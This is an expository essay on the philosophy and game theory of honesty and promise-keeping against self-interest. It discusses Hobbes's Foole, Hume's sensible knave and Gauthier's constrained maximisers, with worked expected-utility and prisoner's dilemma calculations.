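# Honesty and rule-keeping when they conflict with an agent's own utility function

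## The question and the terms it needs

Honesty usually serves a person's own interests, but philosophers and economists have long studied cases where it does not. For example, a buyer has paid a seller €200 for a second-hand bicycle, and the seller has promised to deliver it on Friday. The buyer has no receipt and cannot trace the seller, no court or future customer will hear of the matter, and the seller could sell the bicycle to someone else for €150. Delivering it would cost her that €150 and gain her nothing, since she already has the buyer's money. Could she be justified in delivering it anyway?

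The general question is whether an agent can be justified in telling the truth, keeping a promise or following a rule when doing otherwise would serve its own goals better. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole answer no. The Foole holds that a person should sometimes break a promise once the other side has done its part. The seller is in the same position as the Foole. Attempts to prove the Foole wrong go back at least to Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) calls them the "Reconciliation Project", the philosopher Gregory Kavka's name for the effort to show that prudence requires, or at least permits, what morality demands.

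### Three senses of "justified"

Someone who asks whether the seller is justified in delivering may be asking whether delivery serves her goals, is rational, or is morally required. People often treat these three questions as one, but an answer to one settles the others only with extra assumptions.

An act or a rule has an *instrumental justification* when it serves the agent's goals well. If the seller wants only money, keeping the bicycle serves her goal better than delivering it, because she ends up with €350 in cash and goods instead of €200.

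Rationality differs from this because a person can choose rationally on the basis of a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. In its example, a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle that, unknown to her, contains petrol. Her choice fits her beliefs and desires but does nothing to achieve her goal. Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires anything beyond a fit between means and ends. A madman who wants a nuclear war, and knows which button will start one, is coherent in pressing it. He ought to press it if what people ought to do depends only on their desires, but presumably ought not if their ends must also have some value of their own.

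Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, use the term "maximising conception" for the widespread view that an agent should find the act that best advances all of its ends taken together, given what it believes. They also set out doubts about this view. Sensible people often settle for an outcome that is good enough, and they treat earlier plans as more or less fixed instead of reconsidering them at every choice. The point about plans bears directly on promises. A seller who made up her mind on Monday might not recalculate on Friday, and this is not obviously a failure of reason.

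Morality may require the seller to deliver the bicycle regardless of what she wants, and some philosophers hold that a promise creates a reason to act apart from any value in the promised act. Whether she would be irrational to ignore a moral requirement is a separate question. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, points out that if instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality, being moral is not always rational. So a person can hold without contradiction that the seller morally must deliver, that delivering does not serve her goals, and that keeping the bicycle would be rational.

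### Utility functions and payoffs

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves an agent's goals. Better outcomes get higher numbers, and equally good outcomes get the same number. For a seller who cares only about money, keeping the bicycle might get a 2 and delivering it a 1. The numbers 100 and −7 would work equally well, because only the order matters in a simple ranking.

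A *payoff* is what an agent gets from an outcome, counted in the thing at stake: euros, years of freedom, lives saved. Game theorists often use "payoff" for the utility number itself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* does. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because the same payoffs can go with different utility functions. If the buyer is a nurse who needs the bicycle to reach her night shifts, and the seller cares more about this than about €150, then delivery gets the 2 and keeping gets the 1. The payoffs in euros stay the same and the seller still does what she ranks highest, but her utility function is no longer selfish. The phrase "self-interested agent" misleads many newcomers on this point. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that such an agent need not want to harm others or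 care only about itself; it has its own preferences about states of the world and acts on them.

Where outcomes are uncertain, order alone is too little to go on, and the sizes of the numbers begin to matter. The *expected utility* of an act is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act, and summed:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

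Suppose the selfish seller's utility equals euros, and there is a 10 percent chance that the police find her and take back both the money and the bicycle. Keeping the bicycle then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 350 + 0.1 × 0 = 315, compared with 200 for delivering it. Delivery would have the higher expected utility only if the chance of losing everything exceeded about 43 percent. A *straightforward maximiser* is an agent that picks, at each choice, the act with the highest expected utility.

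One way of using these terms makes the whole question disappear. Many economists infer an agent's utility function from its choices and from nothing else, an approach known as revealed preference. Wallace and Kiesewetter object that virtually any choice then counts as an attempt to maximise utility, and that a standard which nobody can fail to meet is not a standard. A seller who delivered would thereby show that she preferred delivering, and nobody could ever keep a promise against her own utility function. For the question to have content, there must be some other evidence of what the seller wants, such as her conduct elsewhere or what she later regrets. (A seller who really does want to be honest, as one goal among others, is a different case, and for her the conflict may be gone.)

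### Acts, dispositions and rules

Much also depends on what is being judged. It may be a single act, such as delivering this bicycle this Friday; a *disposition*, which is a settled tendency to act in a certain way, such as the seller's tendency to deliver whatever she has sold; or a rule, which is an instruction for anyone in her position.

The same goal can favour a disposition and disfavour the acts that express it. Suppose the seller has forty bicycles a year to sell, each worth €150 to her and priced at €200, and that buyers can tell which sellers deliver. She gains €50 a sale, or €2,000 a year, if she is disposed to deliver, and nothing if she is disposed to keep the goods, because nobody will then buy from her. But once a buyer has paid, delivering the bicycle leaves her €150 worse off than keeping it.

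Darwall (1986) explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* that a theory can consistently recommend acquiring a disposition and still call acting on it irrational, because acquiring it and acting on it are different acts. He finds the same structure in moral philosophy. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can say that the right act in some situation is one that a person would have been right to train herself never to do. Philosophers dispute whether a rational disposition makes the acts that flow from it rational too. David Gauthier thinks it does and Derek Parfit thinks it does not, and Darwall traces their disagreement to their different starting points. Parfit starts from an aim and asks separately how well acts and dispositions serve it. Gauthier starts, at least in part, from a picture of the fully rational person and asks what such a person would do.

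The case for a rule usually rests on what happens when many people follow it, but one seller who secretly breaks a rule may not change the general trust in sellers at all.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model for situations in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences.

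To *cooperate* is to do one's part in the arrangement that is better for both, here by staying silent; to *defect* is to leave it undone. With payoffs in units of whatever is at stake, more being better, and Row's payoff first in each pair, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, which in game theory means that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1. If both had cooperated, each would have gotten 3.

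Other payoffs produce the same dilemma if they keep the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general condition as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (5) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (1), which exceeds the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). The entry also notes that Row has to know only her own payoffs, and nothing about Column's character or plans. A sincere assurance that Column will cooperate therefore does not by itself give Row a reason to cooperate, because if she believes it, she expects 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating.

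The argument does depend on each player ranking the outcomes by its own payoff. Some critics object that real people would cooperate out of conscience or concern for each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misunderstanding, because a proper game already includes the players' own evaluations, so people with such concerns are either playing with those concerns already counted or playing a different game. In the table, if Row values Column's payoff as much as her own and adds the two together, joint cooperation is worth 6 to her and defecting against a cooperator only 5, while cooperating with a defector is worth 5 and joint defection 2. Cooperation is then better for her whatever Column does. Altruists can still face the original problem, though, because they can also have opposed interests, for instance over which charity should benefit. The reasoning in the table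 applies to any goals that rank the four outcomes in the same order as the original payoffs.

Ordinary exchange has this structure too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. In the bicycle sale, the parties instead move one after the other. The buyer cooperates by paying, and the seller then chooses between payoffs of 3 and 5. If he foresees that she will take the 5, he keeps his money, since 1 is better than 0, and the sale never happens. Even a person who would gladly keep her side of a bargain may therefore have a reason not to, if she suspects that her partner thinks like the Foole.

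All this concerns a game played once. Players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection, which changes the calculation. John Nash made a related point about the Rand experiment, in which Flood and Dresher's subjects did not always defect. He observed that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game.

### Kinds of dishonesty, and how the cases differ

The most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out this definition and many objections to it. Suppose a seller knows that a bike's frame is cracked. She lies if she says the frame is sound. She misleads if she says, truthfully, that her brother rode the bike all winter so that the buyer will think the frame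 is sound. She stays silent if she does not mention the frame. Some writers use "lie" for all three. Breaking a promise is different, because a seller who meant to deliver when she gave her word, and later changed her mind, did not lie.

Philosophers have tested the question on cases that differ in how much others can detect. David Hume's sensible knave cheats only when nobody will find out, while Gauthier's bargainers can partly read each other's intentions. The cases also differ in when the benefit arrives, which matters because an agent that already has what it wanted, like the paid seller or the rescued hitchhiker in Parfit's example, can no longer gain that benefit by keeping its word. The agent may value money, honesty itself, everyone's welfare or one particular cause. The parties may share goals, as members of a society of utilitarians would, or want different things, as two campaigners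 for rival causes do.

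## Hume's sensible knave: breaking a rule when nobody will know

The bicycle seller is tempted to keep the goods because nobody will ever find out. In Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, a character called Glaucon describes an extreme form of the same temptation. A shepherd finds a gold ring that makes him invisible whenever he turns it on his finger, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon predicts that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would soon behave alike. On the account he presents, people agree to be just because the harm of suffering injustice outweighs the benefit of committing it, and anyone strong enough to do without the agreement would refuse it.

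Glaucon also proposes a test that compares a perfectly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and asks which of them is happier. Because the just man gets none of the rewards of a good reputation, the test isolates the value of justice itself. Plato's Socrates accepts the test and answers that injustice corrupts the soul, and that this is the worst thing that can happen to a person. His answer may not persuade someone who cares only about money and power.

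Thomas Hobbes tried to do better by appealing to survival, which nearly everyone wants. His opponent is the Foole. *Three against Justice* (Gauthier, 1982) groups the Foole with Glaucon's shepherd and David Hume's later "sensible knave".

### The Foole and Hobbes's reply

Hobbes presents the Foole's argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, just after laying down that people must keep their covenants, which are agreements that at least one side is to carry out later. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that breaking one may be called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, given that reason requires each man to seek his own good. His main example is a man who gains a kingdom by treachery and is then too powerful for anyone to punish.

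The Foole also denies that God exists. Springborg (2010) points out in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that the Foole's opening words adapt a Psalm. The denial matters to the argument because if God saw and punished every breach, no breach would be secret.

Hobbes limits the dispute to cases where the other party has already kept his side of the agreement, as the bicycle buyer has, or where some power will make him keep it. He thinks there is no valid covenant to break when neither side has any assurance that the other will perform.

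Hobbes replies that a man who does something he should expect to destroy him acts unreasonably, even if an unforeseeable accident turns it to his advantage. Somebody who stakes his house on one number at roulette has made a bad bet even if the number comes up. Hobbes argues that breaking a covenant is a bet of this kind. Without a government, nobody can defend himself alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant "and consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so" can join or stay in an alliance only if its members misjudge him. He cannot count on that, and if they throw him out he will die. A usurper likewise cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

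Hobbes is right that a lucky outcome doesn't make a breach reasonable, but a breach with good odds also isn't unreasonable merely because it happened to go wrong. His argument therefore depends on the odds, and he makes them look terrible by treating a breach as if it were publicly announced.

### When others can see the breach

Game theory gives a fairly precise version of Hobbes's reply for breaches that become known. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, follows Robert Sugden and Brian Skyrms in reading Hobbes this way. In the model, people face a series of prisoner's dilemmas. They cooperate with anyone whose record is clean and refuse to cooperate with anyone who has exploited a cooperator. Between two players, this strategy is called *grim trigger*, and a single defection ends cooperation for good.

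Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection. Let *w* be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. A player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

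A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, and so

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.3, defection is worth more, at about 5.4 compared with about 4.3 for cooperation. Vanderschraaf states his condition as a number of expected dealings, which is equivalent with these payoffs. Cooperation is worth more than defection if the players expect more than two rounds.

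The same formula applies to the seller when buyers can tell which sellers deliver. She makes €50 on an honest sale and €200 by cheating, but once she cheats, nobody buys from her again. The threshold is (200 − 50)/(200 − 0) = 0.75. A seller who has forty bicycles a year to sell and expects to stay in business will usually give her next sale more than 0.75 of the weight she gives the current one, so she does better by delivering.

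According to Vanderschraaf, whether Hobbes refuted the Foole depends on the community. Members have little reason to protect their reputations if the community is about to break up. The other members must also be willing to punish. If they cooperate with everyone regardless, the Foole does best by exploiting them all, and he has no reason to start cooperating if they never cooperate with anyone.

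A milder punishment also makes the temptation to break the rule harder to remove. Sugden describes a more forgiving strategy, under which a breaker regains his standing by cooperating a set number of times while the others defect against him. If one such round is enough, the breaker gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation is in his interest only when he gives the next round at least two thirds as much weight as the current one.

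Gregory Kavka and Skyrms raised a stranger objection, which supposes everyone knows that nobody will live to have more than a million dealings. In the millionth, the parties have no future dealings to protect, so they defect. Nothing they do in the dealing before it can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dealing. The argument requires everyone to know the limit, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on, and also to know that everyone is rational. Real communities probably never meet these conditions, so the objection is weaker in practice than the ones about instability and punishment.

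### The knave's exceptions

All of these calculations assume that others learn of the breach. Hume gave the argument from reputation himself in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that a man who promises something accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails. In the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he considers a man who understands this argument and cheats anyway, but only occasionally.

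The passage comes in the middle of Hume's argument that virtue generally makes people happier. He sees one possible exception in justice, by which he mainly means respecting property and keeping promises. Society could not survive without justice, yet a single theft or broken promise may add a good deal to one man's fortune without noticeably damaging society. A sensible knave therefore agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, and he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions."

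His reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a breach brings him 10, which he keeps whatever happens, and that discovery would cost him 200 in lost trust and future business. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the breach changes his expected utility by

10 − 200p

This is positive whenever *p* is below 5 percent. At 1 percent he expects to gain 8, and at 10 percent he expects to lose 10. He can decide case by case, breaking his word when *p* is 1 percent and keeping it when *p* is 10 percent. His record of keeping it will make people less likely to suspect him.

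Secrecy changes the repeated game in the same way. At a weight of 0.9, the future is worth 27 to a player whose partner still trusts him and 9 to one whose partner does not. He therefore loses 18 if exposed, while a single defection gains him 2. If his partner may fail to notice or trace the defection, he gains on average by defecting whenever the chance of exposure is below one in nine, or about 11 percent. The 0.5 threshold is correct only for breaches that are certain to come out, so a player can value the future far more than it requires and still gain by cheating in secret.

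Hobbes also relies on the state, which he wants to threaten covenant-breakers with a punishment greater than the benefit they expect. To deter a knave who is unlikely to be caught, the punishment would have to be much greater. With a gain of 10 and a 1 percent chance of discovery, the total loss must exceed 1,000 before honesty is the better choice. Harsh enough enforcement could deter the knave in many cases, but only by changing the payoffs, and he would still have no reason to be honest where enforcement fails. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, calls this a political answer to the Foole and contrasts it with the moral answer that Gauthier wanted, in which rational people come to constrain themselves.

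Hobbes and Hume might object that perfect secrecy exists only in stories about magic rings. Vanderschraaf replies that many people can come quite close to it. A robber can wear a disguise on a dark street, and a thief can buy goods with a stolen card number. He also imagines an "Invisible Foole" whose ring lets him make covenants while looking like someone else and then vanish. One possible answer even to this character is that his power might not last. Another is that, after enough injustices, the people around him might stop keeping covenants with anyone, which would hurt him too. Both answers have some force against a person who cheats constantly, but Hume's knave cheats too rarely to make others stop keeping covenants.

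### Whether Hobbes answers the Foole

Many scholars think the gap is fatal to Hobbes's reply. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, quotes A. Zaitchik's remark that its problems are "astoundingly obvious". He credits Kavka with the most compelling objection, which is that reason favours the breach if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain large enough.

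Kinch Hoekstra defends Hobbes by arguing that his target is mainly an "explicit" Foole, who says openly that he will break covenants when it suits him. The text gives this some support, since Hobbes writes of a man who "declares" his view, and such a man would struggle to find allies. Peter Hayes answers that only the silent Foole is worth arguing against. Hoekstra may be right about what Hobbes meant, and Hayes about what a reader should want from him. A. P. Martinich defends Hobbes differently, arguing that the Foole must justify his conduct by propositions that are necessarily true if true at all, and that he cannot do so. Doug Jesseph objects that this asks far too much, because it would require a rational person to be certain how his decisions will turn out.

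Others have looked for the explanation in the rest of Hobbes's theory. David Gilboa's *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* (2000) criticises the reconstructions by Kavka and Jean Hampton but still holds that Hobbes was right to call covenant-keeping rational. According to Peacock, Hobbes treats obligation and advantage as separate ideas that coincide in fact. Hobbes then need not say that people should keep covenants only when it pays, but a safe and profitable breach would still be a counterexample to the claim that obligation and advantage coincide. *Reason and Justice* (2023) finds an unresolved tension in Hobbes between the "rational" and the "reasonable", John Rawls's terms for, roughly, the skilful pursuit of one's own ends and a willingness to deal with others on fair terms. The Foole is plainly unreasonable in this sense. Hobbes also needed to show that the Foole is irrational, and he does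 not seem to have done so for secret breaches.

### What Hume concedes and what he offers

Hume does not claim to refute the knave. He writes that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that will convince him. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of treachery has lost a considerable motive to be virtuous, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly. Hume comes close to admitting here that no argument will move such a person.

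Hume instead describes what honest people have and knaves lack: peace of mind, a sense of their own integrity, and satisfaction when they look back on their conduct. He thinks these are necessary for happiness. Suppose a breach would bring a man 10 units of utility, but the risk of discovery lowers that by 2 on average and his disgust at the breach lowers it by another 9. Cheating would leave him worse off by 1, so keeping his word is no sacrifice. A knave who feels no disgust would still gain 8 from the same breach. Hume has explained why an honest person need not envy the knave, but he has not shown that the knave is miscalculating.

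Hume argues that even knaves whom nobody ever catches are "the greatest dupes", because they give up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost almost nothing. His argument may well hold for somebody who cheats to buy luxuries and is miserable without knowing why. But a knave can enjoy conversation and study too, and he may not miss the pleasure of reflecting on his own honesty.

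A few paragraphs earlier, Hume asks the reader to imagine having full power to shape his own disposition. He recommends choosing kindness and friendship, which feel pleasant in themselves and win the goodwill of others. The same argument, extended to honesty, would favor becoming someone who feels reluctant to act dishonestly, and a person with that power might find it persuasive. But Hume recognizes that people who lack generous feelings often wish they had them, and that wishing does not produce them.

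Hume's remaining consideration is that knaves overreach. They intend to cheat in moderation and in secret, but then they give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. This is a prediction about how people behave, and it can be a strong reason for a knave to keep the rules, but only if he has grounds to believe it about himself. Suppose he takes every breach that looks to him like a 1 percent risk. He is right nine times out of ten, but in the remaining cases the true risk is 50 percent. The average risk is then 5.9 percent, which is above his 5 percent limit, and he loses 1.8 per breach on average. If he cannot tell the bad opportunities from the good ones, he would do better to follow a strict rule. The prediction gives no such reason to a knave with better judgement, or to one who faces an obviously safe breach.

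Robson's own defence of Hobbes develops similar ideas. He argues that the first few breaches bring intense guilt, that the guilt accumulates, and that a person who eventually grows numb to it will break more covenants and so run a greater risk of discovery. But the knave's policy starts to lose only if numbness also makes him careless. Fifty breaches, each with a 1 percent risk of discovery, carry a 39 percent chance of at least one discovery, but each was still a good bet when he made it. Robson also grants that the guilt argument holds for many Fooles but not all.

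He has another argument that does not depend on guilt or discovery. A successful cheat learns how easy it is to deceive people, wonders whether his friends are deceiving him, and ends up unable to trust anyone. This harms him if it happens, but many honest people also notice how easily they could have cheated and don't become paranoid. Robson adds that if other people are much like the Foole, his keeping a covenant is evidence that they will keep theirs. But a secret breach cannot cause anyone else to cheat, so this evidence matters only to someone who thinks people should choose acts for what they indicate as well as for what they cause.

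All these psychological harms are also smaller when a person has little time left to live. Robson describes a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract without detection and spend the money on something meaningful to him. Robson accepts that the man appears to be justified, at least prudentially, because guilt or suspicion would have little time to build up.

Hobbes says that a man who avoids unjust acts only out of fear is still unrighteous. He attributes justice to a rare "nobleness or gallantness of courage", which makes a man too proud to owe his comfort to fraud or a broken promise. But Hobbes gives the Foole no reason to want this pride. That is a serious failure if morality has to be justified to self-interested people, but not if, as Kant held, the duty to be honest never depended on their interests.

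## Gauthier's bargainers: keeping an agreement that it would pay to break

David Gauthier tried to give self-interested people a reason to keep their word even when no sovereign will punish a breach or future partner hear of it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defends the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on pursuing one's own interest. But economists equate rationality with maximising one's own utility, which he sees as an obstacle because it seems to leave no room for such a constraint.

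Gauthier doesn't dispute that the Foole can gain by breaking an agreement once the other side has done its part. He asks which kind of person does best when others choose whom to deal with, and argues that the Foole will rarely be offered the agreements he hopes to break.

### Two kinds of agent

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma an agent gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector, and that its utility equals its payoff.

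A straightforward maximiser defects in this game whatever he expects his partner to do. Gauthier's alternative is the constrained maximiser, who does her part in an arrangement on two conditions. The arrangement must give her roughly what a fair bargain would, and she must expect to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, draws attention to the comparison in the second condition. She compares the expected utility of cooperating with 0.2, the value of joint defection, and ignores what she could get by cheating. If *x* is the probability that her partner cooperates, she cooperates when

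0.6x + 0 × (1 − x) > 0.2

which means whenever *x* is above one third. Cheating would bring her x + 0.2(1 − x), which is more than 0.6x for every value of *x*. She knows this and cooperates anyway. But if she thinks that her partner is a straightforward maximiser, she defects just as he does, so she is not an easy victim.

A trader who repays his debts so that people will lend to him again is a straightforward maximiser who thinks ahead, not a constrained one. He will default on his last loan if he can, whereas a constrained maximiser will repay it. Gauthier insists that constrained maximisation "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

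She also turns down bad terms. Suppose a bicycle is worth €150 to its seller and €250 to a buyer. Any price in between benefits both, but if sellers know the buyer will accept any deal that benefits him, they will ask for €249. Gauthier calls such a buyer "broadly compliant" and thinks it is rational to be "narrowly compliant", which means cooperating only on terms that are nearly fair and waste little of the possible gain. He tests fairness with a rule called *minimax relative concession*. It measures what each party gives up as a share of the most it could have claimed, and makes the largest such share as small as possible. Each party to the bicycle sale could claim at most €100, so the rule sets the price at €200, where each gives up half.

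### Why a maximiser would choose constraint

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers, and an agent must decide which to be before he meets anyone. If the constrained maximisers would cooperate with him either way, he should choose straightforward maximisation. He would then get 1 from half of his partners and 0.2 from the rest, an average of 0.6. As a constrained maximiser he would get 0.6 from half of them and 0.2 from the rest, an average of 0.4.

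Gauthier objects that this calculation lets the straightforward maximiser deal with cooperators who have no idea what he is. If everyone's disposition is transparent, constrained maximisers will see that he intends to exploit them and will defect. He then gets 0.2 from everybody, while a constrained maximiser still averages 0.4. With *r* for the share of constrained maximisers, u₂ for the value of joint cooperation and u₁ for the value of joint defection, the constrained maximiser expects

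ru₂ + (1 − r)u₁

which is greater than u₁ whenever there are any other constrained maximisers at all. So an agent who wants only to maximise his own utility has a reason to become someone who doesn't always maximise it. The straightforward maximiser would happily sign the same agreements, but nobody who can see his intentions will sign them with him.

An earlier version of the argument assumed this transparency, as Derek Parfit pointed out. Gauthier responded by assuming only *translucency*, which means that other people can judge an agent's disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty. They will sometimes be wrong, and whether constraint benefits the agent depends on how often.

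### The condition for translucent people

Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him but he recognises her and exploits her. In every other case both defect and get u₁.

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and they recognise each other with probability *p*. When this happens, she gains u₂ − u₁ over joint defection. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r and falls victim to him with probability *q*, in which case she gets 0 and so loses u₁. Her expected utility is therefore

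u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁

A straightforward maximiser gets u₁ unless he manages to exploit a constrained maximiser. He meets one with probability *r*, succeeds with probability *q*, and then gains 1 − u₁. His expected utility is

u₁ + rq(1 − u₁)

Constraint pays when the first total is larger than the second, so when

rp(u₂ − u₁) > rq(1 − u₁) + (1 − r)qu₁

Dividing both sides by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition, which Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, quotes in the same form:

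p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/[r(u₂ − u₁)]

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating, which is always greater than 1 because an agent gains more by cheating a cooperator than by cooperating with her. The second term reflects the loss from being cheated by straightforward maximisers, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

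With u₂ at 0.6 and u₁ at 0.2, the first term is 2. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the second term is 0.5, so successful recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 3, and a constrained maximiser expects 0.30 while a straightforward one expects 0.28. If *q* rises to 0.3, the ratio falls to 2, and the straightforward maximiser does better, expecting 0.32 while the constrained maximiser expects 0.29.

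The threshold rises to 6.5 when only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, and to 51.5 when only one in a hundred are. Becoming trustworthy may therefore be a mistake in a society of Fooles, even for someone who reads other people quite well.

The formula leaves out the possibility that one constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and exploits her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this possibility to the model but still finds that the argument has a flaw concerning what the other agents are choosing.

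### How well people read each other

Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says little about whether this skill exists or how anyone develops it. Psychologists have studied it, with mixed results.

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment that comes close to Gauthier's set-up. They let strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then privately played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. About 74 percent of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81 percent of the time. Predictions of defection were right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for random guessing.

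These figures allow a rough estimate of *p*/*q*. They imply that people expected cooperation from about 89 percent of those who then cooperated and about 60 percent of those who then defected. If the members of a pair judge each other independently and equally well, *p* is 0.89 × 0.89 and *q* is 0.60 × 0.89, so *p*/*q* is 0.89/0.60, or about 1.5. This estimate favours Gauthier's case, because a cheat who defects against everybody does not need to recognise his victim first.

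With the payoffs used so far and 74 percent constrained maximisers, the ratio would have to be about 2.2 for constraint to be worthwhile, and it is lower than that. If joint cooperation were worth 0.9 instead of 0.6, the threshold would fall to about 1.2 and constraint would be worthwhile. Half an hour of conversation may therefore be enough to make constraint worthwhile when honest dealing yields nearly as much as cheating, but too little when cheating yields much more.

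Research on lie detection gives Gauthier less support. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis combined studies in which some 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. They were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They believed 61 percent of the true statements and 53 percent of the lies, a ratio of about 1.15, which is below the ratio required even with the more favourable payoffs.

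Neither result is decisive, because these studies measured how people judged single choices or statements, while Gauthier's argument is about settled dispositions. His premise seems reasonable for people who know each other well, but doubtful for strangers such as the bicycle buyer.

Gauthier thinks people should cultivate the ability to detect insincerity. If constraint looks irrational to someone who keeps getting cheated, he says, the real irrationality is having neglected this ability. But straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to practise seeming sincere. *Morals by Convention* reports Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's criticism that an opaque person may look transparent to attract partners, and that successful deception may be worth more than cooperation. In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) sides with Gauthier but accepts that straightforward maximisation could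 become the right policy if people became much less translucent. He adds, in Gauthier's favour, that constrained maximisers get into difficulty only when somebody misjudges somebody else, whereas straightforward maximisers do badly together even if they know each other perfectly.

*Translucent Players* (2014) also models readable intentions, but without the special disposition. A player who plans to cooperate believes that his partner would detect a change of plan with probability α and change her own plan in response. In the game above, switching to defection would bring him 1 with probability 1 − α and 0.2 with probability α, or 1 − 0.8α on average. Cooperating brings him 0.6, so he should cooperate if α is at least 0.5. He is still maximising his expected utility at every step. But this only works while the partner can still react, which a buyer who has already paid for a bicycle cannot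 do.

### When everyone chooses a disposition

Gauthier's agent treats the share of constrained maximisers as fixed, even though the other people are supposed to be rational agents who are choosing dispositions too. Franssen argues that this reasoning suits a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to say that people must consider each other's reasoning when they choose whether to cooperate but ignore it when they choose a disposition. Gauthier might answer that the choice of a disposition is only a device for showing which disposition is better to have. Mintoff replies that the difficulty then returns, because which disposition is better also depends on what the others are like.

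The objection matters because, in a population of straightforward maximisers, the first person to become a constrained maximiser would gain nothing from her readiness to cooperate and would risk exploitation. The population would therefore stay as it was. Gauthier's argument may explain why it is worth remaining trustworthy among trustworthy people, but not how a group of Fooles could become trustworthy one by one.

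Even two constrained maximisers who recognise each other might fail to cooperate. If each cooperates only when she expects the other to, both may wait, like two friends who would each go to a party only if the other went. Richmond Campbell's solution is to give constrained maximisers another recognisable trait, such as a readiness to return cooperation once a partner has cooperated first. Each can then look for that trait instead of predicting a choice that depends on her own.

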